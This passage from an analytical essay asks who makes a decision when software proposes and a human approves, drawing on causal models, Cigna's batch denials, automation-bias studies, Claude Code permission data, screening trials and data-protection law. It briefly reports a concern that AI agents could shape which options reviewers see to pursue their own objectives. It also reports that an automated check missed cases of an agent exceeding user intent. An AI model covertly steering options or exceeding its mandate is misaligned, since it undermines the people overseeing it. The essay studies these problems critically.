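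### Steps that respond to their consequences

The tests so far start from one outcome and look for its causes. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead look for the variables in a system that represent decisions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. This is broader than "AI agent" as used so far, since it can include firms and mice. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would choose other prices if its customers cared less about price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, even though it stops the water.

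Their main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice became slippery enough to reduce the mouse's chance of going the intended way to 0.25, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would head left.

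Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by pairing every ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its inputs. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for its reward is the likely location of the cheese. The algorithm works in three stages.

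1. It finds the causal arrows. Experimenters hold every variable fixed except two, vary one of these, and see whether the other responds. In the example, changing the location of the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule.
2. It looks for special arrows between mechanisms, which the researchers call terminal. Suppose that the mechanism for a choice responds to the mechanism for a result. The arrow is terminal if the choice still responds when the result affects nothing further, and stops responding when the choice itself affects nothing.
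3. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility, or goal, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.

The second stage separates goals from means. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, so position is only a means. The cheese is a goal because it matters to the mouse even if nothing further depends on it.

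Now suppose the retailer replaces its agent with a fixed script that closes every account scoring above 0.9. If mistaken closures became less costly and the break-even score fell to 0.8, the script would still use 0.9, so its output is not a decision. A head of policy who knew about the new costs would change the threshold, but not if the script ignored it. The threshold is therefore the decision, and the money saved is the utility. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a thermostat is not an agent by itself but becomes part of one if the system includes the designers who would have built it differently.

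They also conclude that a model trained by trial and error is generally not an agent once training ends, although the training process is. A language-model agent may be different, because it can read about new consequences while running. Suppose the retailer's engineers change the closure tool's description to say that closing an account now wipes out the customer's gift balance. If the agent starts proposing freezes, it has adapted without retraining. The engineers should then tell it that nobody acts on its proposals. If it still avoids closure, it fails the second half of the test for a terminal arrow, and may be reacting to alarming words instead of consequences.

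A skeptic could dispute even a pass by treating the tool description as one more input, like the fraud score. The agent's input would then have changed, but its rule for turning inputs into proposals would not. The modeler has to decide whether the description is an input or part of how the agent learns about its mechanisms.

The clerk passes the test easily, since people usually change what they do when they learn that its effects have changed. A clerk who approves out of habit also passes, as long as news about the gift balances would break the habit. On Mele's account, though, this clerk may not have decided anything about this customer. *Discovering Agents* gives a test of which steps can respond to consequences, so it is less helpful for finding out whether anyone did respond in a particular case.

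The algorithm is guaranteed to be correct only under strong assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and that experimenters can change every mechanism in ways the agents know about. It can also fail when agents share a goal. In one example, a human and a robot assistant want the same thing, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. If the retailer's clerk and software both aimed only to reduce fraud losses, the algorithm could merge them in the same way, which would not help a customer who wanted to know which of them decided.

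### Where the uncertainty disappears

The settling test located the decision at the point where the question stopped being open. Information theory offers a way to measure this over many cases. The entropy of an outcome, in bits, is a measure of uncertainty about it. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. An outcome with probabilities p and 1 − p has entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

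These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. The agent proposes closing 500 of 1,000 cases. The clerk keeps 10 of those 500 open and closes 10 of the other 500.

| | Account closed | Account left open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposed closure | 490 | 10 |
| Agent did not propose closure | 10 | 490 |

Half of the accounts close, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the proposal can predict the outcome with 98% accuracy, which leaves h(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits of uncertainty. The proposal therefore accounts for about 0.86 bits and the clerk for about 0.14.

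In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure a person's causal responsibility with this ratio, which divides the uncertainty left after the automation's output by the total uncertainty. They object that 1/(k + 1) applies to a single known event after the fact, whereas designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average. When they applied their measure to a model of an autonomous weapon, the human's share was often low even though the operator could override every recommendation.

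The score is a sensible measure of how much a reviewer adds to what the software has already determined, but it gives some odd results because it reflects unpredictability, and careful judgment is only one possible source of that. A clerk who tossed a coin in every case would score 1, the maximum. A clerk who reversed every proposal would score 0, because the outcomes would be perfectly predictable from the proposals. A clerk who studied every file and agreed with every proposal would also score 0.

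The credit each step gets also depends on the order in which the auditor examines them. The clerk's click matches the outcome in all 1,000 cases, so an auditor who looked at the clicks first would credit the clerk with the whole bit of information and the agent with nothing. If a fixed script had made the proposals by comparing scores with 0.9, an auditor who already knew the scores would learn nothing more from the proposals.

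The rule gets 0 bits in this calculation only because it never varied in the sample. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 would have changed 150 of the outcomes, more than seven times the clerk's 20 reversals. No analysis of the original 1,000 cases could reveal this effect.

Varying the rule would only partly solve the problem. Suppose that the 150 were all accounts that would close instead of staying open, and that the retailer tried each threshold on a random half of its cases. The rule would account for only about 0.02 bits, because knowing the threshold barely helps to predict what happened to an unnamed customer. An auditor who knew each customer's file, and could predict everything except the threshold from it, would attribute 0.15 bits to the rule. Counting the outcomes that each would change seems a better way to compare the rule with the clerk.

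### What the modeler must choose

Someone has to choose the variables before applying any of these formulas, and that choice can change which variable is labeled a decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a model with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer instead, because a different thermometer would exist if people measured temperature on another scale. Similarly, if a model of the retailer's fixed script omitted the threshold, the algorithm could label the closures as decisions, and the head of policy would no longer appear in the analysis.

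Adding a variable can have just as large an effect. In the two-clerk example, suppose a modeler adds a variable for "only the second clerk approved". Its actual value is 0 because both clerks approved. Halpern analyzes a forest fire with the same structure, and his reasoning implies that the first clerk's approval is a cause by itself, while the second clerk's is not even part of a cause. Adding the variable would therefore help the second clerk's legal defense. Halpern defends this kind of result on the grounds that including the variable implies that the modeler cares whether the outcome came about through the first factor.

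The modeler also has to choose what to compare each step with. Suppose the retailer replaces the clerk's approval with a one-hour window for objections, and the clerk watches but doesn't object. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a required approval (a "gate"), which is necessary for every output, from a chance to veto (a "switch"), which is necessary only for the outputs it changes. On their account, the clerk made no causal difference to this closure.

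The but-for test here compares the silent clerk with one who objects, and it counts the silence as a cause because an objection would have kept the account open. Baum and Laux instead compare the silent clerk with no clerk at all. Du and Chen include an omission in their model only if someone had a duty to act. Their rule seems the best of the three for this purpose, since it includes a clerk whose job is to object and excludes the engineer who could have cut the power. But it requires someone to write down the duties first.

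Finally, the modeler has to choose a level of detail. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the person overrides it. The person is a gate if the modeler is studying lane changes, but not if the modeler is studying route choice. Similarly, if the retailer let its agent freeze accounts by itself but required approval to close them, the clerk would be a gate for closures and not for freezes. A modeler who treated "fraud handling" as one process could not say that a human approved all its outcomes.

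*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to agency in general, arguing that calling something an agent requires prior choices about the system's boundary, the causal variables, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective, when it should be an objective feature of a system.

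The objection has some force as a point about what agency is, but it matters less in a dispute over one account. Once the customer and the retailer agree on the variables and the comparisons, the answer no longer depends on anyone's perspective, and they can test it by rerunning the case. Halpern thinks it is an advantage that people who accept his definition can still disagree about the model, because they usually disagree about the model anyway. He is right, but the retailer is better placed to argue about it, since it has the logs and will probably build the model. Unless the customer knows enough to ask for the threshold as a variable and 0.8 as a comparison, the analysis may cover only the steps from the agent's proposal to the clerk.

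## Does a human approval step mean that a human decides?

If an analysis covers only the steps from the agent's proposal to the clerk, the retailer can easily say that the clerk decided, because the clerk is a person who saw the proposal and could have refused it. Many organizations reason this way when they add an approval step to a pipeline. Whether they are right depends on what the reviewer could see and do at the time, which can't be learned from the click alone.

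### What an approval needs

An approval is a decision only if the reviewer has information, time, competence, the authority to refuse, and an alternative to choose. The retailer's clerk needs to see the order history as well as the agent's summary, and needs enough time to read it. The clerk also needs to know what fraud looks like and where the agent tends to go wrong. If a manager queries every refusal, the clerk has less authority to refuse than the company's rules suggest. If refusing to close an account means letting a suspected fraudster keep shopping, the clerk has only a poor alternative to approval.

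These five conditions make it possible for a clerk to decide, but they do not guarantee it, because the clerk can still approve without reading. An approval that lacks even one or two of them can be close to meaningless.

In 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described such a case at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed.

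These doctors had the training and formal authority to judge the claims, but former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to deny. If he is right, the company had made its decisions when it wrote the list. In 2014, for example, Cigna officials added a test for nerve damage that the company had been paying for without review, after estimating that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4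 million. Those officials had much more information, time and opportunity to choose otherwise than a doctor who later signed fifty of the resulting denials in ten seconds.

### Who chooses what the reviewer sees

Most reviewers have longer than 1.2 seconds, and many read what they are sent. Decision-support software is meant to inform a person's choice and leave the choice to that person, but its advice can influence even these reviewers in ways that nobody intended. In *The decision-point-dilemma* (2021), the philosopher Laura Crompton argues that this unintended influence prevents anyone from properly determining the "decision point", the place in the interaction where the decision occurs, and so makes it hard to say who is responsible.

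Suppose the clerk reads "probable fraud, score 0.93" and then opens the customer's file, which shows three recent orders to three different addresses. After that message the orders look like fraud, but without it they might have looked like birthday presents. The software only gave advice, so it seems wrong to say that it decided. But the advice partly shaped the clerk's judgment, so it also seems wrong to treat the approval as an independent check. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly observes that a person can stay responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they attend to and how confident they feel, and adds that most research on this looks only at the operator.

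One could reply that all advice influences people, and that a doctor who consults a colleague still decides. That seems right when the doctor would have noticed bad advice. The dilemma is most serious when the reviewer would have accepted the advice even if it were bad, and researchers can measure whether that is the case.

A reviewer's choice also depends on which options the reviewer sees. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) defines "selection power" as the capacity to influence an outcome by shaping which options exist, which of them people see, and how the system presents them. The retailer's rule allows closing an account, freezing it or doing nothing. If the agent sends the clerk only a proposal to close, the clerk can only close the account or do nothing. A clerk who would have preferred a freeze may approve the closure as the lesser evil, and the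 log will record agreement.

Every option in S can comply with every rule while the outcomes still drift from what the organization wanted. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this "cosmetic alignment" and worry about agents that exploit it to pursue their own objectives. An ordinary design choice can have the same effect. If the clerk's screen has no freeze option because an engineer gave it only two buttons, it would be misleading to credit the agent with the power to remove that option.

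The clerk could recover some of it by sending proposals back and asking for a freeze, but can't do anything about accounts that never reach the queue. If the agent leaves a real fraudster alone, the clerk has no proposal to reject or send back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* makes a similar argument about software that nominally advises surgeons. Such software has what the article calls "effective decision influence" if its output shapes which treatments surgeons consider or whether they regard a patient as eligible.

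De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose generating the options outside the agent and narrowing them by fixed procedures that the agent can't alter. In simulated financial cases, this stopped the agent from determining the outcome outright, but the selections still tended to concentrate on some options. They claim only that selection is often the dominant risk in regulated fields where actions are irreversible.

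### How far people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the software did not flag them (errors of omission).

One reason people let wrong suggestions through is that correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. Many approval screens make refusing more work than approving. At the retailer, a reviewer might be able to approve with one click but have to write a reason to refuse.

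*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) reports a series of experiments on whether people learn to stop trusting bad advice. Participants answered a question, received advice from a language model and could then change their answer. Some models were helpful and others were consistently wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each question adjusted their trust to how reliable the model was, but not by enough. A consistently wrong model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. That figure fell to 21%, which was not significantly above chance, only when people had been very confident and had seen the model repeatedly get things wrong.

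When participants received no feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. On the final questions, which gave no feedback, models changed participants' minds 89% of the time when the participants had started out unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident. Even consistently helpful human advisers persuaded participants less often than a language model of mixed quality did.

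Answering quiz-like questions is different from reviewing accounts for a living, and an experienced clerk may be confident more often than these participants were. The finding about feedback is more worrying for the retailer. Honest customers whose accounts it closes may complain, but some will shop elsewhere. The clerk who approved the closures will probably never hear about the complaints or the lost customers, and could work for years without learning how often the agent is wrong.

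### What a low override rate can show

Organizations seldom run experiments on their reviewers, but most can calculate an override rate, the share of the software's proposals that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that reviewers agree with the proposals because the proposals are good, so it doesn't prove that the software is deciding, though critics often take it as proof.

Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

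override rate = ec + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 closures and 30 of them are wrong. A careful clerk reads every file and rejects exactly those 30, so c = 1, f = 0 and the override rate is 3%. A careless clerk rejects 3% of proposals at random, so c = f = 0.03 and the override rate is also 3%, but this clerk catches only about one of the 30 mistakes on average. You can't tell the two clerks apart by their override rates, and for the same reason a rate of 30% wouldn't prove that a clerk was any good.

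This ambiguity matters for AI agents because people approve nearly everything the agents propose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands in a programming session are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve the great majority of them.

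One way to tell the difference is to plant errors, which measures c directly because whoever plants them knows which proposals are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

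So for these testers, a high approval rate mostly reflected habit. Anthropic ran the study to support replacing approval requests with an automated check, its "auto mode", which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But this doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, since they had just as little to lose at the start. Another possible explanation is that the testers who reached fifty requests were careless to begin with.

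The comparison does not show that software outperforms an attentive person. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company said that switching to the check is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this gap is probably because there are many reasonable ways to plan a task and users prefer some to others. But users can also compare a plan with their own idea of the job while it is still easy to change course. If the aim is to have a person decide, reviewing a few plans seems a better use of that person's attention than reviewing hundreds of commands.

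Many users no longer decide on every command individually. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some commands to run without a request for approval. A person who writes such a rule has moved from human approval to policy-setting for the commands it covers. They have approved all of those commands in advance, including any they would have refused if asked.

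Another way to separate judgment from habit is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that this reduces over-reliance. It also gives auditors useful evidence. If the clerk writes "close" before the agent's proposal appears and then approves a closure, the clerk has exercised judgment even with an override rate of zero. Where the two answers differ, an auditor can count how often the clerk switched to the agent's answer, and how often that was a mistake. But the clerk has to do the whole job each time, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. The retailer could limit the extra work by doing this for a random sample of accounts.

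Adding an explanation to each proposal takes less effort but is less dependable. The same research found that explanations can make people rely on the software even more, and that they help mainly when checking the output is much easier than solving the problem alone.

Organizations can also look at what happens when someone else reviews the case afterwards. When Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Appeals can reveal wrong denials only if patients make them, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal denials of this kind. In its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance program for older people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorize a procedure in advance. About 80%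 of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. That means about 16% of all the refusals were overturned, and some of the patients who did not appeal may have had good cases too. These refusals went through a different process from the batch denials, so we can't use them to estimate how many batch denials were wrong, but they are a reason for an insurer not to treat its own doctors' agreement as proof that its denials are sound.

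### A trial in which the software allocated attention

People and software worked together well in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of the women are healthy. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI.

The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. In earlier studies, 87–90% of the cancers detected by screening were in examinations scoring 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read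 alone. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists were told to read the image before turning on the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers the follow-up of the women to find cancers that screening had missed.

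| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000 women) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
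| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 women | 1.76 per 1,000 women |

The radiologists detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the result met the standard the researchers had set in advance for showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse.

We can reasonably say that the radiologists decided whom to recall, because they had the images, the training, two real options, and a consensus meeting for difficult cases. The software mainly determined how much human attention each woman received. For roughly nine women in ten, its score meant that no second radiologist looked at the images. The researchers had settled this in advance by setting the threshold between scores of 9 and 10.

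The division was less clear for the highest scores. Under the protocol, radiologists had to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. This instruction covered about 530 women in a group where radiologists recalled 1,110 in total, so it could have influenced a large share of the recalls. For these women, the software's score made recall the default, and the radiologist needed a reason to depart from it. The radiologists also knew every woman's score while reading, so even the first look was not fully independent. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the way the software distributed the second readings.

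Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists' judgments more separate from the software's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a procedure in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This procedure found more cancers than conventional reading did at its best, and the researchers judged the combination of three readers superior. The software could add cases for people to discuss but could not influence whether a radiologist flagged an examination. The drawback was that two people still had to read every image.

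### Ben Green's critique

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and avoid answering for them. Letting people override the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because they often override in the wrong cases, so c is too low and f is too high in the terms used above.

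Green would move the main safeguard from human approval of an algorithm's outputs to approval of its deployment, an approach he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

Green also acknowledges some evidence in favor of human reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse caught many of the errors in an algorithm's risk scores. He also accepts that asking people to judge a case before they see the algorithm's output can help. So the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, although it fits Cigna's batches and Claude Code's permission requests well.

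Another reply is that people do more for a decision than catch errors. *Owning Decisions* discusses the philosopher Reuben Binns's argument that only human judgment can do justice to the particulars of an individual case. This is a good reason to keep people in a pipeline, but only if they look at those particulars. Van Terheyden received no more individual justice from a Cigna doctor who never opened his file than he did from the list.

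Another option is to keep the person but have them act while the AI checks. *Who is controlling whom?*, which reports experiments on security decisions, suggests this because people struggle to supervise software they cannot predict. Nobody would then have to stay alert through hundreds of correct proposals. But a business like the retailer's would lose most of its savings, because it used an agent to avoid having a clerk investigate every account.

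The Swedish trial is closer to an example of Green's proposal than a counterexample to it, because the researchers specified who would read what and tested the whole arrangement against the existing one before recommending it. Green's proposal covers government agencies, and no public body would review the retailer's plans this way. The retailer's risk committee could still ask for the same kind of evidence before approving the agent, starting with how many planted mistakes the clerk catches at the end of a shift.

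## Where do data protection and administrative law place the decision?

Judges usually see a pipeline only after someone has complained, whereas a risk committee can test it with planted mistakes before approving an agent. Judges must also apply statutes that attach rights to a "decision" but often don't define the word. Courts and legislators in Europe, Australia and the United States have given it different meanings, partly because they were protecting different things.

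Few of their rules would cover the retailer's closure exactly as described. Some apply only to public agencies, and others only to matters such as loans, housing or jobs. Comparing them sometimes means changing a fact, such as making the retailer a bank.

### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organization may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents, but must then provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the result.

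On a literal reading, a company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". A version of this problem arose in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

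The judges considered three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and it had to have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. They easily found the second condition met, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.

The third depended on what lenders did with the score. At paragraph 48, the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. They concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating it is "in itself" a decision.

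This reasoning places the decision at the scoring stage. The judges looked for human involvement in producing the score, not in refusing the loan, so having a bank employee read OQ's application would not have changed the answer as long as the bank still relied heavily on the score.

The judges treated SCHUFA's score as a decision in itself, even though only the lender could refuse the loan. Their main concern was that people could otherwise lose their right to an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the lender had decided, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have had it. Dividing the work between two companies could therefore have deprived her of an explanation.

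That is a strong reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores but a weaker reason to believe SCHUFA made the decision, because legislators could have created the same right to an explanation without calling the score a decision.

Paragraph 48 is also ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. Lenders might refuse low-scoring applicants because of the score, or because the applicants' incomes and debts would have led to refusal anyway. The Court of Justice accepted the German court's finding without investigating which was true.

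Suppose the retailer buys its fraud scores from another company. If nearly every account scoring above 0.9 is closed, SCHUFA suggests that the score is the decision, and the customer can ask the scoring company to explain it. If the agent often proposes a freeze instead, its proposal is a better candidate for the decision. But if the retailer runs the agent itself and keeps its records, the gap in protection that worried the judges mostly disappears, and a court might treat the proposal as preparation for the decision.

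Calling the score a decision would not necessarily make the closure unlawful. The GDPR lets national law authorize automated decisions, and its preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example.

### Article 22 since SCHUFA

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

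In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed text replaces the right with a list of conditions under which organizations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal doesn't define "decision" either, so it adds nothing to SCHUFA on whether a preparatory step counts as one.

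### A tax letter that nobody had decided on

OQ wanted the score to count as a decision so that she could find out how SCHUFA had produced it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), a taxpayer wanted a computer-generated letter to count as a decision because it favored him.

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, discussed this with him by phone and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. According to the resulting letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

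Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel more than A$75,000. In May 2015, the office refused most of the request and demanded another A$344,604.90. Pintarich argued that the letter had already canceled the interest and that the office could not decide the matter again.

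He lost by two judges to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision of this kind needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. They agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant his payment would settle the whole debt. But nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the first element was missing. Their test is close to Mele's idea of deciding as a mental act, but it also requires the official to make the result known.

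Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. Kerr argued that if an official could disown that letter, nobody could safely rely on what an agency sent them. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

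The majority's rule has some merit, since an error in a template could otherwise cancel thousands of people's taxes. But agencies have other ways to deal with errors. Kerr pointed out that Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a mistaken decision as invalid, and that the tax office had chosen not to argue this. Kerr's approach seems fairer to Pintarich, who couldn't have known what Celantano was thinking and had taken on a large loan because of the letter.

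The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare, which Kerr doubted. The office eventually canceled part of the interest, but Pintarich still owed the rest and had to pay the legal costs of the appeal. The judges would not consider whether the letter was a binding contract, or a promise that the office had to keep, because his lawyers had not raised these arguments at trial.

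The ruling still allows for some decisions to be made by computers under Australian law. The majority accepted that their two elements might not suit every legal question. Parliament can also legislate otherwise, and Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program can make decisions that count as an agency's own.

In 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. From December 10, 2026, a change to Australia's Privacy Act requires organizations to disclose in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make significant decisions about people, or that do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. This duty applies even if nobody identifies which step made the decision,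 but it would not have helped Pintarich keep the benefit of his letter.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the category of solely automated decisions but defines them as decisions taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision was the product of profiling. Organizations can make most solely automated decisions, but they must inform the person affected and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the outcome. The limits are tighter when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

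Under this test, the clerk's click isn't enough by itself. If the retailer argues that the head of policy provided meaningful human involvement by setting the 0.9 threshold, a court should probably reject the argument, even though the head of policy may have thought harder about the threshold than the clerk did about any customer. People set up every automated system, so if setting the rules counted as involvement in each decision, hardly any decision would be solely automated.

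California's privacy regulations take a similar approach, covering technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, a phrase that CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, quotes in its comments on Colorado's law. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the regulations exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The regulations apply to decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, so they would not cover an ordinary store account.

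Both tests protect a person's chance to have somebody consider their case, and companies that provide that chance have fewer obligations. But companies may settle for the appearance of review. An auditor who checked only whether reviewers had training and formal authority would have approved of Cigna's batch denials.

### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, can apply even when a person has made the final decision. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which includes software that produces scores, rankings or recommendations about individuals. The law defines a "consequential decision" as "a decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates to providing something in a "covered domain", or to the consumer's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for" it. The covered domains are education, employment,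 housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. The definition also covers prices and terms that could in effect exclude a consumer.

The word "action" makes this definition much wider than the Australian majority's. If a bank closes someone's account, it has taken an action about a consumer, whether or not anyone at the bank reached a conclusion about it.

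The duties apply when software is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The software's output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", meaning a more than trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully changing how people make the decision. A recommendation can therefore be enough to bring a closure under this law, whereas some trading rules do not count advice as a decision.

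The retailer's closure would probably fall outside the statute, because a store account isn't in a covered domain and the statute excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. But the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, counts deposit and checking accounts as financial services, and one of its sample notices reads "Bank ABC closed your checking account." Suppose a bank's agent proposes closing accounts because of repeated overdrafts, and a clerk approves the proposals.

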